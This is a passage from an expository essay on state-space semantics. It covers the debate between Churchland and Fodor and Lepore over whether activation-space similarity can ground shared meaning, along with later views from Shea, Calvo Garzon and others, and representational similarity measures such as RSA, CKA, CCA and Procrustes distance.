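| ROCK and BRICK | 0.30 | 0.85 |
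| ROCK and DOG | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| BRICK and DOG | 0.67 | 1.04 |

For me a rock is more like a brick, and for you it is more like a dog. The correlation between our distances is only about 0.10, so by this measure, as Fodor and Lepore say, we think of these things differently. The measure captures the difference because it uses your whole space, including the extra dimension that mine lacks.

Churchland's words don't commit him to the claim about embedding either. In the passage that Fodor and Lepore quote, he says that if two spaces contain solids of the same shape, each solid lies in a subspace "of some orientation or other". A triangle, for instance, always lies in a plane, whether the space has three axes or eighty, and the plane may be tilted relative to every axis. So two spaces can contain the same triangle without sharing any axes. Fodor and Lepore's version, in which one person's axes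 are a subset of the other's, is a different and much less plausible idea.

### The same pattern in a bigger brain

Fodor and Lepore's objection to the claim about brain states is more serious. They imagine a small brain in which a certain pattern of activity has the function of making the animal flee. Then they add neurons without changing the connections among the original ones. The original neurons may still produce the same pattern, but it need not make the animal flee, because its effects now depend on what the new neurons do. If brain states are classified by what they do, a state's position in the space isn't enough to determine even what kind of brain state it is.

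A change to the small vowel-and-consonant network shows the same thing. Reversing the signs of the weights into its output unit, from 2 and −1 to −2 and 1, changes the sign of every total, so the network classifies the vowels as consonants and the consonant as a vowel. Its hidden layer hasn't changed, so its distance correlation with the original network is 1.

Laakso and Cottrell avoid such cases by comparing only networks that give the same outputs for the same samples. This restriction is sensible, but it means that the evidence that two networks share contents comes partly from their outputs as well as from the arrangement of points.

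### What the distances leave open

Suppose three points in a network's hidden layer stand for red, green and blue, and each is at a distance of 1 from the other two. There are six ways to assign the names to the points, and the distances are the same in all six, so the arrangement alone doesn't determine which point stands for red. With five points all the same distance from one another, there are 5! = 120 possible labellings.

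Unequal distances reduce this freedom. In an earlier example, red and yellow were 0.3 apart, red and blue 0.4, and yellow and blue 0.5. That triangle fits onto itself in only one way, so swapping any two labels changes the distances between colours. Human colour vision has similar irregularities. For instance, the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so exchanging the two would distort the space.

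But irregular distances can't show that the points stand for colours in the first place. A network trained on speech might place /b/ and /p/ 0.3 apart, /b/ and /s/ 0.4 apart, and /p/ and /s/ 0.5 apart. If we pair red with /b/, yellow with /p/ and blue with /s/, the distances in the two networks have a correlation of 1, even though the speech network doesn't represent colours.

Laakso and Cottrell would never make this comparison, because they pair points that come from the same stimulus. To do that, an experimenter has to look outside the networks at what produced each point. Once the points are paired, the distances show how well the two arrangements agree, but only the pairing guarantees that both arrangements concern colour.

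Adding more points makes an accidental match less likely but doesn't remove the problem. The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of it in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members has any structure you like if you can choose the relation between them. Churchland can reply that only real similarities count, not relations invented to produce a match. That seems right, but the arrangement of points in a hidden layer does not show whether it is supposed to match the real similarities between colours or those between sounds.

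The map theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. If a map represented whatever its lines fit best, a bad enough map of Crete would be an accurate map of some other place, or a map of nowhere, rather than an inaccurate map of Crete. A paper map is of Crete because the mapmaker surveyed Crete and intended to map it. An activation space has no mapmaker, so something else must determine what it represents, such as what it responded to during training.

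### How much do causes add?

The second part of Churchland's 1998 account, causal relations to the environment, easily distinguishes the two networks in the last example, because light from coloured surfaces produces the points in one and sounds produce those in the other. Causes can also show which of three equally spaced points represents red.

This again raises Fodor and Lepore's question of what the distances then contribute. A two-factor answer is that causes fix the content of some points, and distances from those points fix the content of the rest. On a flat surface, distances from three known points that don't lie on one line determine a location. In three dimensions, four known points are enough if they don't all lie in one plane.

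David Hume's missing shade of blue fits this answer. He imagined someone who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought this person could form an idea of the missing shade by noticing the gap between its neighbours. The missing shade has never caused anything in this person's mind, but its place among the other blues is enough to identify it.

Churchland discussed a stranger case in a 2005 paper on what he called chimerical colours. People who stare at a yellow patch and then look at something black can see a blue that is as dark as black but still clearly blue. No ordinary surface has that colour, but the experience has a place in colour space, close to both blue and black. Examples like these make it plausible that position in the space contributes something of its own to perceptual states. They give much less reason to think that distances from a few anchored points could fix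 the content of a concept like MORTGAGE.

Calvo Garzon uses an example of Quine's to argue that causes also leave some questions about content open. A linguist notices that the speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word may mean "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. His alternative translation is "99% undetached rabbit part", meaning a part that makes up 99 per cent of a rabbit and is still attached to the rest.

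He imagines training a recurrent network on two sentences of the unknown language, "blanco gavagai" and "blanco gato", which people say when they see a white rabbit and a white cat. Three more networks learn different English translations.

| Network | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A | There is a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
| B | There is an undetached part of a white rabbit | There is a white cat |
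| C | There is a white 99% undetached rabbit part | There is a white 99% undetached cat part |

In network B, "white" is related differently to rabbits and to cats, so the network's trajectories should not match those of the network trained on the unknown language. In A and C, "white" is related to both animals in the same way, so Calvo Garzon expects the trajectories of both networks to match those of the unknown-language network. Two incompatible translations would then satisfy Churchland's criterion. Causal relations can't decide between them, because rabbits and 99 per cent of rabbits are always present together.

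Churchland told Calvo Garzon that network C's trajectories would probably have extra kinks, corresponding to the extra words. Calvo Garzon answered that networks trained on the whole of English would have the same vocabulary, since any English speaker can talk about undetached rabbit parts. Churchland's suspicion still seems reasonable, because network C's sentences are longer and a recurrent network moves to a new point with every word. Calvo Garzon hoped to run the experiment, but the argument in his thesis relies on a prediction.

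The argument works better without network C. We can leave network A unchanged and say that all its states concern 99 per cent of animals. Its distances and causal relations are the same under this interpretation and the usual one, so they give no reason to prefer the usual one. Causal theories of content like Fodor's have the same problem, so it doesn't count in their favour. But Churchland claimed to have a criterion for accurate translation, and it can't rule out this strange interpretation.

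### Clusters and the job they do

Shea tries to connect vehicle and content by looking at what a network has learned to do. His vehicles are clusters of activation vectors, because a single hidden unit's role varies too much from one trained network to another. In the stronger version of his proposal, all the vectors in a cluster count as the same vehicle, much as a computer treats any voltage above some threshold as a 1.

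The reason for giving clusters a content is to explain why trained networks often respond correctly to inputs they have never received. Part of the explanation is that the new inputs produce vectors in the existing clusters, but this doesn't explain why vectors in those clusters lead to correct answers. According to Shea, they do because the new inputs share a property with the old ones that matters for the task, and the cluster tracks that property.

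He contrasts this with a network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on the original photographs but failed badly on new ones. The pictures with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to respond to the light. The story is unpublished and may not be true, but it illustrates the difference between tracking the right property and tracking one that happened to occur alongside it.

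To find the content of a cluster, Shea's theory requires three steps:

1. Take the training samples that the network classifies correctly and that produce vectors in the cluster.
2. Look for properties that these samples have in common and that are relevant to the properties the outputs stand for, either as causes or as part of what those properties consist in.
3. Keep what distinguishes these samples from the ones in the layer's other clusters.

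The cluster's activation then represents the current sample as having the remaining property. In NETtalk, one large cluster contains the vowels. Being a vowel is relevant to how a letter sounds, and it distinguishes this cluster from the consonants. So when an input produces a vector in that cluster, the network represents the letter as a vowel. If the letter is a consonant, the network misrepresents it. The theory thus allows for misrepresentation, which a theory that relies only on fit does not.

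Shea takes two things for granted. The first is the content of the outputs, which the designer sets by deciding what each output unit stands for. Shea acknowledges that content in the hidden layer is therefore derivative. The second is a distinction between natural and artificial properties. Every sample in a cluster of reds is also "red or blue or green or yellow", and Shea needs to exclude this as the cluster's content. He does so by allowing only properties that could figure in laws of nature, and leaves it to other philosophers to explain which properties those are.

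In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) again urged philosophers to specify which things in a network carry content. He used his own proposal to argue that connectionist networks do have representations.

In the thesis, Shea says that Fodor and Lepore's objections fail because they still treat each hidden unit as a semantic dimension. This is unfair, since they accused Churchland of confusing hidden units with semantic dimensions. But Shea does provide the argument they said was missing, from similar arrangements to similar contents. If two networks group the same samples together in producing the same outputs, his three steps assign the same contents to their clusters, however many hidden units each network has.

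### Can networks share contents without sharing an arrangement?

Shea concludes that a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient evidence that two networks share content, provided that the networks form clusters and have learned the same task from the same samples. He does not think a high score is necessary for shared content, because two networks could have clusters with the same contents in different places.

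The experiments with small face networks make more sense on Shea's theory than on Churchland's. On Churchland's theory, those networks had very different concepts despite their high score, because there was almost no overlap in which people they represented as alike. Shea's theory compares networks by which photographs fall into the same cluster, and those groupings were largely the same across the networks.

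But if shared content requires only this, the score may add little to what we already know from the outputs. Shea himself suggests that the clusters in Laakso and Cottrell's networks may be only rough versions of the five output colours. A more interesting case is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in simple sentences. Its hidden layer separated nouns from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although neither the input nor the output code marked these categories. If two such networks had the same clusters, they would share a structure that nobody had built into their codes.

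Calvo Garzon offers a reason to think that people with the same concept often have different arrangements. A dog breeder and someone who has met only a few dogs can both tell dogs from other animals, but they learned to do so from very different examples. All of Laakso and Cottrell's networks, by contrast, learned from the same set of samples.

Calvo Garzon illustrates this with a network that adds two numbers, each between 0 and 0.5 in steps of 0.1. There are 36 possible pairs, but a network can learn to add them all from just five, if those five are well spread out. Another network might learn from fourteen pairs, most of which add up to between 0.2 and 0.4. This sample is poorer, so the network would need to see many more pairs to add as well as the first. He expects that even when both can add equally well, their hidden layers will be arranged differently and their correlation will be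 low. He doesn't report a test, though it would be easy to train the two networks and compare their responses to all 36 pairs.

If he is right, Churchland has to say that two networks that add equally well may use different concepts to do it. Shea can accept the prediction and reject this consequence, because on his theory the arrangement is used to identify the clusters and is not part of what they represent. For example, the invented colour networks A and C differed in which colour was closer to red. If each point is the centre of a cluster, both networks have a cluster for red, one for yellow and one for blue, so the contents are the same.

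This reply depends on Gottlob Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but differ in sense because they present it in different ways. Shea's theory deals only with reference. He regards the arrangement of the clusters as a further respect in which networks can be alike, and denies that it is a kind of sense. The theory therefore no longer explains what Churchland most wanted to explain. The distances between clusters reflect the fact that orange is more like red than like blue, but this fact plays no part in what the cluster for orange represents.

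Evan Tiffany had already proposed separating the vehicles from their content in "Semantics San Diego Style", which appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy* as Fodor and Lepore's reply. According to Shea, Tiffany held that state-space semantics is best understood as a way of picking out vehicles, and that we need some other theory to explain what they mean. Tiffany thought that we must know what the points in two networks represent before we can compare their arrangements.

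Shea objects that we only have to know which sample produced which point. We can find that the points for samples 17 and 40 lie close together in both networks without knowing that both samples are red. He is right, but his own procedure starts with the samples that the network classifies correctly, and an output can be correct only if it means something. So Tiffany was right that some content has to come from outside the hidden layer, though it need not be the content of the hidden layer's own points.

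Jesse Prinz accepts the division between cause and structure more readily than Churchland did. In *Empiricism and State Space Semantics*, he credits Churchland with answering some of Fodor and Lepore's objections, but thinks both sides declared victory too soon. In *Furnishing the Mind* (2002), he argues that concepts are made of perceptual representations. A concept's reference depends on its causal relations to things in the world, including the things from which the person first acquired it, while its perceptual representations account for how the person thinks of those things. On a theory like this, two people's concepts of a dog can refer to the same animals but differ in structure, and comparing distances would reveal only the difference in structure.

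### The same gap in claims about large models

The same problem arises when researchers compare large AI models. Different models often treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and some researchers have concluded that the models are converging on a single representation of reality (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis). In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that this conclusion does not follow, because similarity between models does not show what either model represents.

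They use a puzzle of Fodor's called the disjunction problem. Suppose that seeing a dog activates a certain state in the brain. The light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina also cause that state, so it isn't clear why it should represent the dog instead of one of them. A horse in poor light may sometimes activate it too. We would like to call this a mistake, but if the state represents whatever causes it, it represents dogs or badly lit horses, and there has been no mistake. Two models could share this state and respond to the same horses in the same way. They would be perfectly aligned, but we would still have to ask whether the state represents dogs in either of them.

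Landau and Keren turn to theories that tie content to function. According to Ruth Millikan and others, a state represents dogs if it evolved to help an animal respond to dogs. This seems to rule out AI models, which did not evolve, but in a later book, *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea allows a system's states to acquire functions through learning from success and failure. Landau and Keren therefore want researchers to identify the vehicles inside a model, show how they contribute to its success at particular tasks, and trace how later parts of the model use them. They accept that a more modest claim, that large models learn similar statistical structure from their data, does not require a theory of content.

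Their proposal depends on identifying a model's function, which is not obvious for language models. For example, Elman's network separated words for people from words for animals within the animate nouns. Its task was to predict words, so by Shea's earlier rule these clusters represent kinds of word. To say that they represent people and animals, one would have to show that the network had a function involving people and animals themselves, and predicting the next word in a list of sentences does not seem to be one. There is a better case for attributing such a function to a language model that also controls a robot or answers questions about photographs, even if the distances between its states are exactly the same.

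## Can similarity of meaning replace sameness of meaning?

Even a perfect measure of how similar two people's concepts are might not give philosophers what they want from a theory of meaning. Semantic holism makes it unlikely that two people ever mean exactly the same thing, and many of its defenders say that similar meanings are enough. In the first half of *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore argue that similarity probably can't do any of the four things they want from a theory of meaning: give the conditions under which sentences are true, explain how the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts, account for translation, and support explanations of people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires.

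### "Nixon is dead"

A theory of meaning should imply that the sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. A traditional theory assigns the man to the name "Nixon" and the property of being dead to "is dead", and the sentence is true if the man has that property. Fodor and Lepore guess that a theory based on similarity would instead assign to "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is presumably one of them, so on this theory the sentence could be true while Nixon was still alive.

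Settling for rough truth doesn't help. The proposal counts a sentence as roughly true when what its subject refers to is similar to the things its predicate describes. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

However, a defender of similarity need not use similarity to fix truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore say that, as far as they know, no similarity theory changes the ordinary notion of a word's extension, the set of things it applies to. A defender can adopt a two-factor theory in which causal relations to the world fix the extension, and use similarity only to compare how people think about the things in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) gives the example of two people discussing whether pork chops are better in Memphis than in Portland. They may associate different beliefs with these words, but their sentences are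 true in the same circumstances, so they can still agree or disagree.

Churchland's 1998 account could take this form, since it includes causal relations as well as distances. But it would then still rely on sameness of reference, and would have to explain why the two factors go together. Fodor and Lepore asked, for example, why a word couldn't play the same role in a person's thinking as "water" but refer to the number four. Their argument about Nixon applies to any theory that relies on similarity alone, however it measures similarity, but not to one that uses similarity for only part of meaning.

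### Cats, leopards and explosions

People can understand sentences they have never heard before, apparently because they know the words and the rules for combining them. Fodor and Lepore think this requires each word to contribute the same meaning wherever it occurs. "Brown" has to mean the same in "brown dog" as in "brown cat", and whatever is part of its meaning has to be part of the meaning of both phrases.

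They claim that this principle becomes false if we replace "is part of the meaning" with "is similar to part of the meaning". For example, cats and leopards are both felines, so "cat" is similar in meaning to part of the sentence "the leopard is on the mat". Leopards and explosions are both dangerous, so that sentence has something in common with "the explosion caused a lot of damage". But no part of the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat".

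The example shows that similarity isn't transitive, since A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. It is not a counterexample to the altered principle, because that principle is about a word or phrase inside a longer expression, and the leopard sentence is not part of the explosion sentence. To get from one to the other, Fodor and Lepore need to assume that a word's meaning in one sentence is only similar to its meaning in the next.

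A defender of similarity can reject this assumption. Churchland wanted to compare different people, and one person's concept BROWN can be exactly the same in "brown dog" and "brown cat" even if it is only similar to another person's. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) describes a system that works like this: word2vec, introduced in 2013, which learns a vector for each word from a large collection of text and uses the same vector in every sentence. Later language models adjust a word's vector to suit the surrounding words, but they start from a fixed one.

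Two people who mean similar things by their words may not mean similar things by their sentences. Suppose we have aligned their activation spaces, and their vectors for each word are at most 0.1 apart. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, their vectors for a twenty-word sentence can be as much as 2 apart, but if it is the average, they can't be more than 0.1 apart. Both rules ignore word order, so neither is a serious theory of sentence meaning, but they show that some ways of combining words preserve similarity and others don't. Fodor and Lepore don't show that every adequate rule would, like the sum, turn small differences between words into large differences between sentences.

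They also have an argument about composition that doesn't depend on similarity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they object that people infer that a pet fish weighs less than three ounces, although this doesn't follow from its being a pet or from its being a fish. If meanings were inferential roles, the meaning of "pet fish" would not come from the meanings of its parts. Ned Block replies that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" can itself belong to the inferential role of "pet". Whether or not this reply works, the argument is about inferential roles and would be just as strong if two people's roles were identical.

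### Translating an infinite language

Fodor and Lepore's argument about translation depends on their argument about composition. A language has infinitely many sentences, but a theory of how to translate it must be finite. They suppose that such a theory would list pairs of words, such as *chat* and "cat", and add rules for building translations of longer expressions. If the rules don't preserve similarity, a good list of word pairs won't be enough to translate sentences.

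Under the adding rule, even small differences between two people's words add up to a large difference in a long enough sentence. A similarity theorist therefore needs a better rule, or has to accept that the theory covers only sentences of moderate length. The second option would give up the infinite case, the only one Fodor and Lepore think is worth caring about, but it would cover all the sentences that people actually translate.

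Requiring sameness causes problems for translation too. Grindrod and colleagues mention an example from the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure: English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat of a sheep, while French uses *mouton* for both the animal and its meat. On Saussure's view, "sheep" and *mouton* therefore differ in value, although each is often the right translation of the other. Similarity seems to describe such cases better than sameness does. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge part of its appeal, since translation, like similarity, is probably not transitive. A translation of a translation may be a poor translation of the original.

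### Wanting a diamond

The fourth test is about explaining actions. If a woman wants a diamond and believes that she can get one only by going to a certain shop, then, other things being equal, she will try to go there. Her desire and belief explain her action only if what she wants is the same as what she believes she can get at the shop. An imitation diamond is similar to a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond doesn't usually want an imitation.

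In Fodor and Lepore's other examples, people can care a great deal about which of two very similar twins they marry, and a landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, partly because stripes camouflage the tiger. They argue that much of what minds do is respond differently to similar situations.

In all these examples, one person needs to tell two similar things apart. They show that similarity can't replace sameness within a single mind, but a theory that compares different people's concepts doesn't have to claim that it can. When Ann wants a diamond and believes that the shop sells diamonds, the same concept, her DIAMOND, occurs in both thoughts. Ben's thoughts about diamonds can likewise share his concept. The rule about desire and belief then applies exactly to each of them, and similarity matters only when a psychologist groups them as people who want diamonds.

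This reply doesn't fully protect a holist, because thinking takes time. If the contents of Ann's thoughts depend on all her beliefs, drawing a new conclusion changes what she means by the words she used to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, strictly speaking, this would make her inference invalid. So a holist needs similarity of meaning to link Ann's earlier thoughts to her later ones, as well as her thoughts to Ben's.

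### Similar in what respect?

Fodor and Lepore explain all these failures by a general difference between identity and similarity. There is no further question of how two identical things are identical, but things that are only similar are similar in some respect, and it can matter which one. An imitation diamond is like a diamond in appearance but not in price, and the price may explain why someone buys it.

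Calling two meanings similar is uninformative unless we specify the respect in which they are similar. Grindrod and colleagues cite the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that any two things are similar in some respect. If communication only required the speaker's meaning to be similar to the hearer's in some respect, every conversation would succeed. They therefore define similarity of meaning as closeness in a vector space, which gives it a definite value.

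They illustrate this kind of space with invented counts of how often three words occur near three others.

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

One common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", and about 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". But if we leave out the column for "bark", the cosine for "dog" and "cat" rises to almost exactly 1. The cosine measures precisely how similar two words are in a given respect, but someone still has to choose that respect by deciding which columns to include.

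Grindrod and colleagues think researchers can decide how many axes to use by testing how well different models perform, for instance at judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is sensible, but a space that works well for one purpose may work badly for another. The general principle therefore requires a similarity theory to specify which similarities matter for a given explanation, and a number alone does not specify this. The principle is not an objection to every similarity theory.

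### Shea's limiting case

Shea replies to a different objection, that it makes sense to call contents similar only if contents can also be identical. He accepts this condition but says it is met, because identity is the limiting case of similarity, where Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a score of 1. Two networks would reach that score if they had the same architecture and starting weights and received the same training samples in the same order. This hardly ever happens in practice, but a holist can say that identity is possible, though rare.

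This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. But Fodor and Lepore had already said that their opponents treat sameness of meaning as a limiting case that may never occur, and the four tests concern what similarity can explain when meanings are not the same.

A score of 1 also doesn't guarantee identical contents. Suppose Ann has slightly different concepts for diamonds and imitations, while Ben represents both by the same point.

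| Pair of concepts | Distance for Ann | Distance for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND and IMITATION | 0.2 | 0 |
| DIAMOND and BREAD | 1 | 1 |
| DIAMOND and DOG | 1 | 1 |
| IMITATION and BREAD | 1 | 1 |
| IMITATION and DOG | 1 | 1 |
| BREAD and DOG | 1 | 1 |

The two lists of distances have a correlation of exactly 1, and so do their rankings. Yet Ann's concepts let her tell a diamond from an imitation, and Ben's don't. Laakso and Cottrell could exclude this case if the task required telling diamonds from imitations, because they compare only networks that give the same outputs. A stricter measure would also exclude it by requiring the distances in one space to be proportional to those in the other. So the example is a problem for this score but not for similarity in general.

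A single score for a whole layer also can't compare one cluster with another, as Shea points out about Laakso and Cottrell's measure. Two networks may get a low score even though some of their clusters have the same content. They may also get a high score when they differ only in the distance between the two concepts that explain some action, because that distance is one of many.

Grindrod and colleagues instead compare meanings word by word. If a word has the same hundred nearest neighbours in two spaces, they take this as evidence that both spaces represent it similarly, even if the spaces have different numbers of axes. They cite a 2016 study by Hamilton and colleagues, who used lists of neighbours to check that their method had captured known changes in meaning, such as the shift of "awful" from "impressive" to "bad". Grindrod and colleagues also built language models from growing collections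 of text, and found that a word's relations to other words changed least when it was used frequently and consistently.

This is more informative than an overall score, but it wouldn't show the difference between Ann and Ben, since IMITATION is the nearest neighbour of DIAMOND for both. To explain why only Ann refuses the imitation, we have to look at the distance between the two concepts and at how each person uses it.

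### Pollock's comparison through perception

Lists of neighbours are easy to compare when the neighbours are words, because the same spelling can identify a word in both spaces. Comparing concepts is harder. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a married couple seem to have similar concepts of cats because both believe that cats make good pets. But they share this belief only if they also mean the same by "pet", which a holist denies.

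Pollock's *Mental content, holism and communication* defends a holistic theory that is also internalist, meaning that content depends only on what is inside the thinker. In "Holism, conceptual role, and conceptual similarity" (2020), Pollock proposes comparing two people's networks of concepts through the perceptual representations connected to them. If these representations are similar, they can support the comparison even when the two people have no concept in common, and without relying on the external world.

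Connecting concepts to perceptual representations answers the complaint that similarity of concepts presupposes identity of concepts. Unlike Hume's empiricism, this approach doesn't require concepts to be made of perceptual representations. It probably works better for CAT than for PRIME NUMBER, whose connections to perception are more remote. It also makes the Nixon test harder to pass, because in a purely internalist theory, causal relations to the world can't fix what "dead" applies to.

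Pollock's work on communication fits better with the principle about respects. In another paper from 2020, listed on PhilPeople, Pollock rejects the idea that one fixed standard explains when communication succeeds. A hearer doesn't always have to grasp exactly what the speaker expressed, and success isn't always proportional to how much the hearer grasps. For example, a chemist and a cook have different beliefs about sugar, but this rarely matters when one offers the other some for their coffee.

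### Can Churchland reject the tests?

Fodor and Lepore expected Churchland to reply that his theory was more radical than they had realised and was never meant to do the four traditional jobs. They answered that they saw no reason to give up the old problems for new ones that nobody could yet list, and called the offer "a pig in a poke".

Churchland had some reason to reject the list, since he meant his theory to cover animals that have no language, and so no sentences like "Nixon is dead". But he can't reject every test. He said his 1998 account gave a criterion for accurate translation, so he has to show that the criterion works. And if similar concepts are supposed to explain why people or animals act alike, he has to say which similarities produce similar actions.

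Churchland has the best case for rejecting the truth-conditions test. If an activation space is a map, as he later argued, it can be more or less accurate without being true or false. A map of Crete that puts a village half a mile from its real position may still be good enough for a driver. "Nixon is dead" can't be approximately accurate in this way, so a theory that applies to maps would need something more to apply to sentences.

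## How do later similarity measures work, and why do they disagree?

Laakso and Cottrell's score measures one way two hidden layers can be alike, and researchers have since devised many other scores. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams cites a review that found well over thirty methods in use. Some measure whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same shape, and others measure how well one network's activations predict the other's. These methods can give very different scores for the same two networks.

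### From networks to brains

Matching units is even harder for brain researchers than for people who study artificial networks. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons, and voxels have no obvious pairing with a model's hidden units. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the dissimilarities between activity patterns instead. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe putting these dissimilarities in a square table, the representational dissimilarity matrix, and correlating it with the table for another brain region, person, species or model.

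This is essentially Laakso and Cottrell's procedure. Kriegeskorte's *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models* (2009) cites their 2000 paper as related work, along with Shepard's research on similarity.

The main difference is that brain researchers often use measures other than Euclidean distance. A popular one is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is 0 for perfectly correlated patterns and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are 3.7 apart by Euclidean distance, but their correlation distance is 0 because it doesn't depend on the overall level of activity. Correlation distance needs more than a few units to work well. In the earlier colour example, network A's response to red was (0.1, 0.1), and its correlation with any other pattern is undefined because both units have the same value.

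Researchers often correlate the ranks of the dissimilarities instead of their sizes. To test whether two tables agree more than expected by chance, they shuffle the stimulus labels of one table many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as with the original labels.

With this method, Kriegeskorte and others compared how humans and monkeys respond to the same pictures in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from recordings of single cells, yet the two sets of dissimilarities were correlated. However, the human region was better at distinguishing human faces, and the monkey region was better at distinguishing the faces of monkeys and apes.

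Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a study of colour that is closer to Churchland's concerns. Brouwer and Heeger found that patterns in visual area V4 were arranged much like the colours in human perception. The patterns in V1, an earlier visual area, also carried enough information to tell the colours apart, but their arrangement did not match perception. So two areas can distinguish the same colours but differ in which ones they represent as alike.

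### Centred kernel alignment

The standard measure in machine learning is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for comparing hidden layers, building on work by Laakso and Cottrell, among others.

CKA first centres each network's activations by subtracting each unit's average over all the inputs. Then, for every two inputs, it multiplies their centred activations unit by unit and adds the products. This inner product is positive if both inputs move the layer away from its average in roughly the same direction, and negative if they move it in roughly opposite directions. The inner product of an input with itself is its squared distance from the average. The inner products form a square table for each network, and CKA measures how well the two tables agree.

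If the matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the centred activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top line adds up the squares of all the inner products between a unit in one network and a unit in the other. It can't be negative, so CKA runs from 0 to 1.

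To test the measure, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks with the same ten-layer design but different random starting weights. They argued that, under a good measure, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear prediction and at most 15.1% for methods that use canonical correlation. But when they repeated the test on Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, all the measures passed.

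### Canonical correlation

The measures that did badly in this test allow much more freedom in lining up two layers. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) describe each unit by its list of responses to all the inputs, and then proceed as follows:

1. In each layer, find the directions in activation space along which the responses vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variation.
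2. Find the weighted sum of directions in one layer and the weighted sum in the other that correlate most highly across the inputs.
3. Find the next most highly correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller layer has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations.

The first step removes directions that are mostly noise. Raghu and colleagues found that a layer with 512 units worked nearly as well when they restricted it to 25 well-chosen directions.

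Without the 99% cut, the method is ordinary canonical correlation analysis (CCA), and stretching a layer along one axis doesn't change the score. A good argument for this invariance is that a network's behaviour can stay the same when one axis is stretched. In the earlier example, such a stretch cut network A's distance correlation with itself to 0.37.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that this freedom is too great. They prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent, any score with this invariance is the same whatever the activations are. Some layers of image networks have more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that separately trained networks tend to share their largest directions of variation, so the amount of variation along each direction carries information.

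Their formulas show how the two measures treat size. Let $\mathbf{u}_i$ be the pattern of responses along one layer's $i$th main direction, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda_i$ the amount of variation in that direction. With $\mathbf{v}_j$ and $\mu_j$ for the other layer and $p$ for the number of units in the smaller one, a version of CCA that averages squared correlations is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

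CCA weights every direction equally, while CKA weights each direction in proportion to its variation. This makes CKA less sensitive to noise, but it also means that a few directions can determine the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that two of their image networks agreed along only about ten directions in the last hidden layer. The networks sorted pictures into ten categories, so the agreement may largely reflect the labels, as in the small face networks that Townsend studied.

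### Rotating one network onto another

Procrustes distance answers a more literal version of Churchland's question about whether one solid can be turned or reflected to fit another. After centring both sets of activations, one finds the rotation or reflection that brings the points of one network as close as possible to the matching points of the other:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert X-YQ\rVert_F.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. If one network has fewer units, adding units that are always 0 makes the matrices the same width. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that the result depends on the overall scale of the activations. Another version avoids this dependence by measuring the angle between the two sets of activations after the best rotation.

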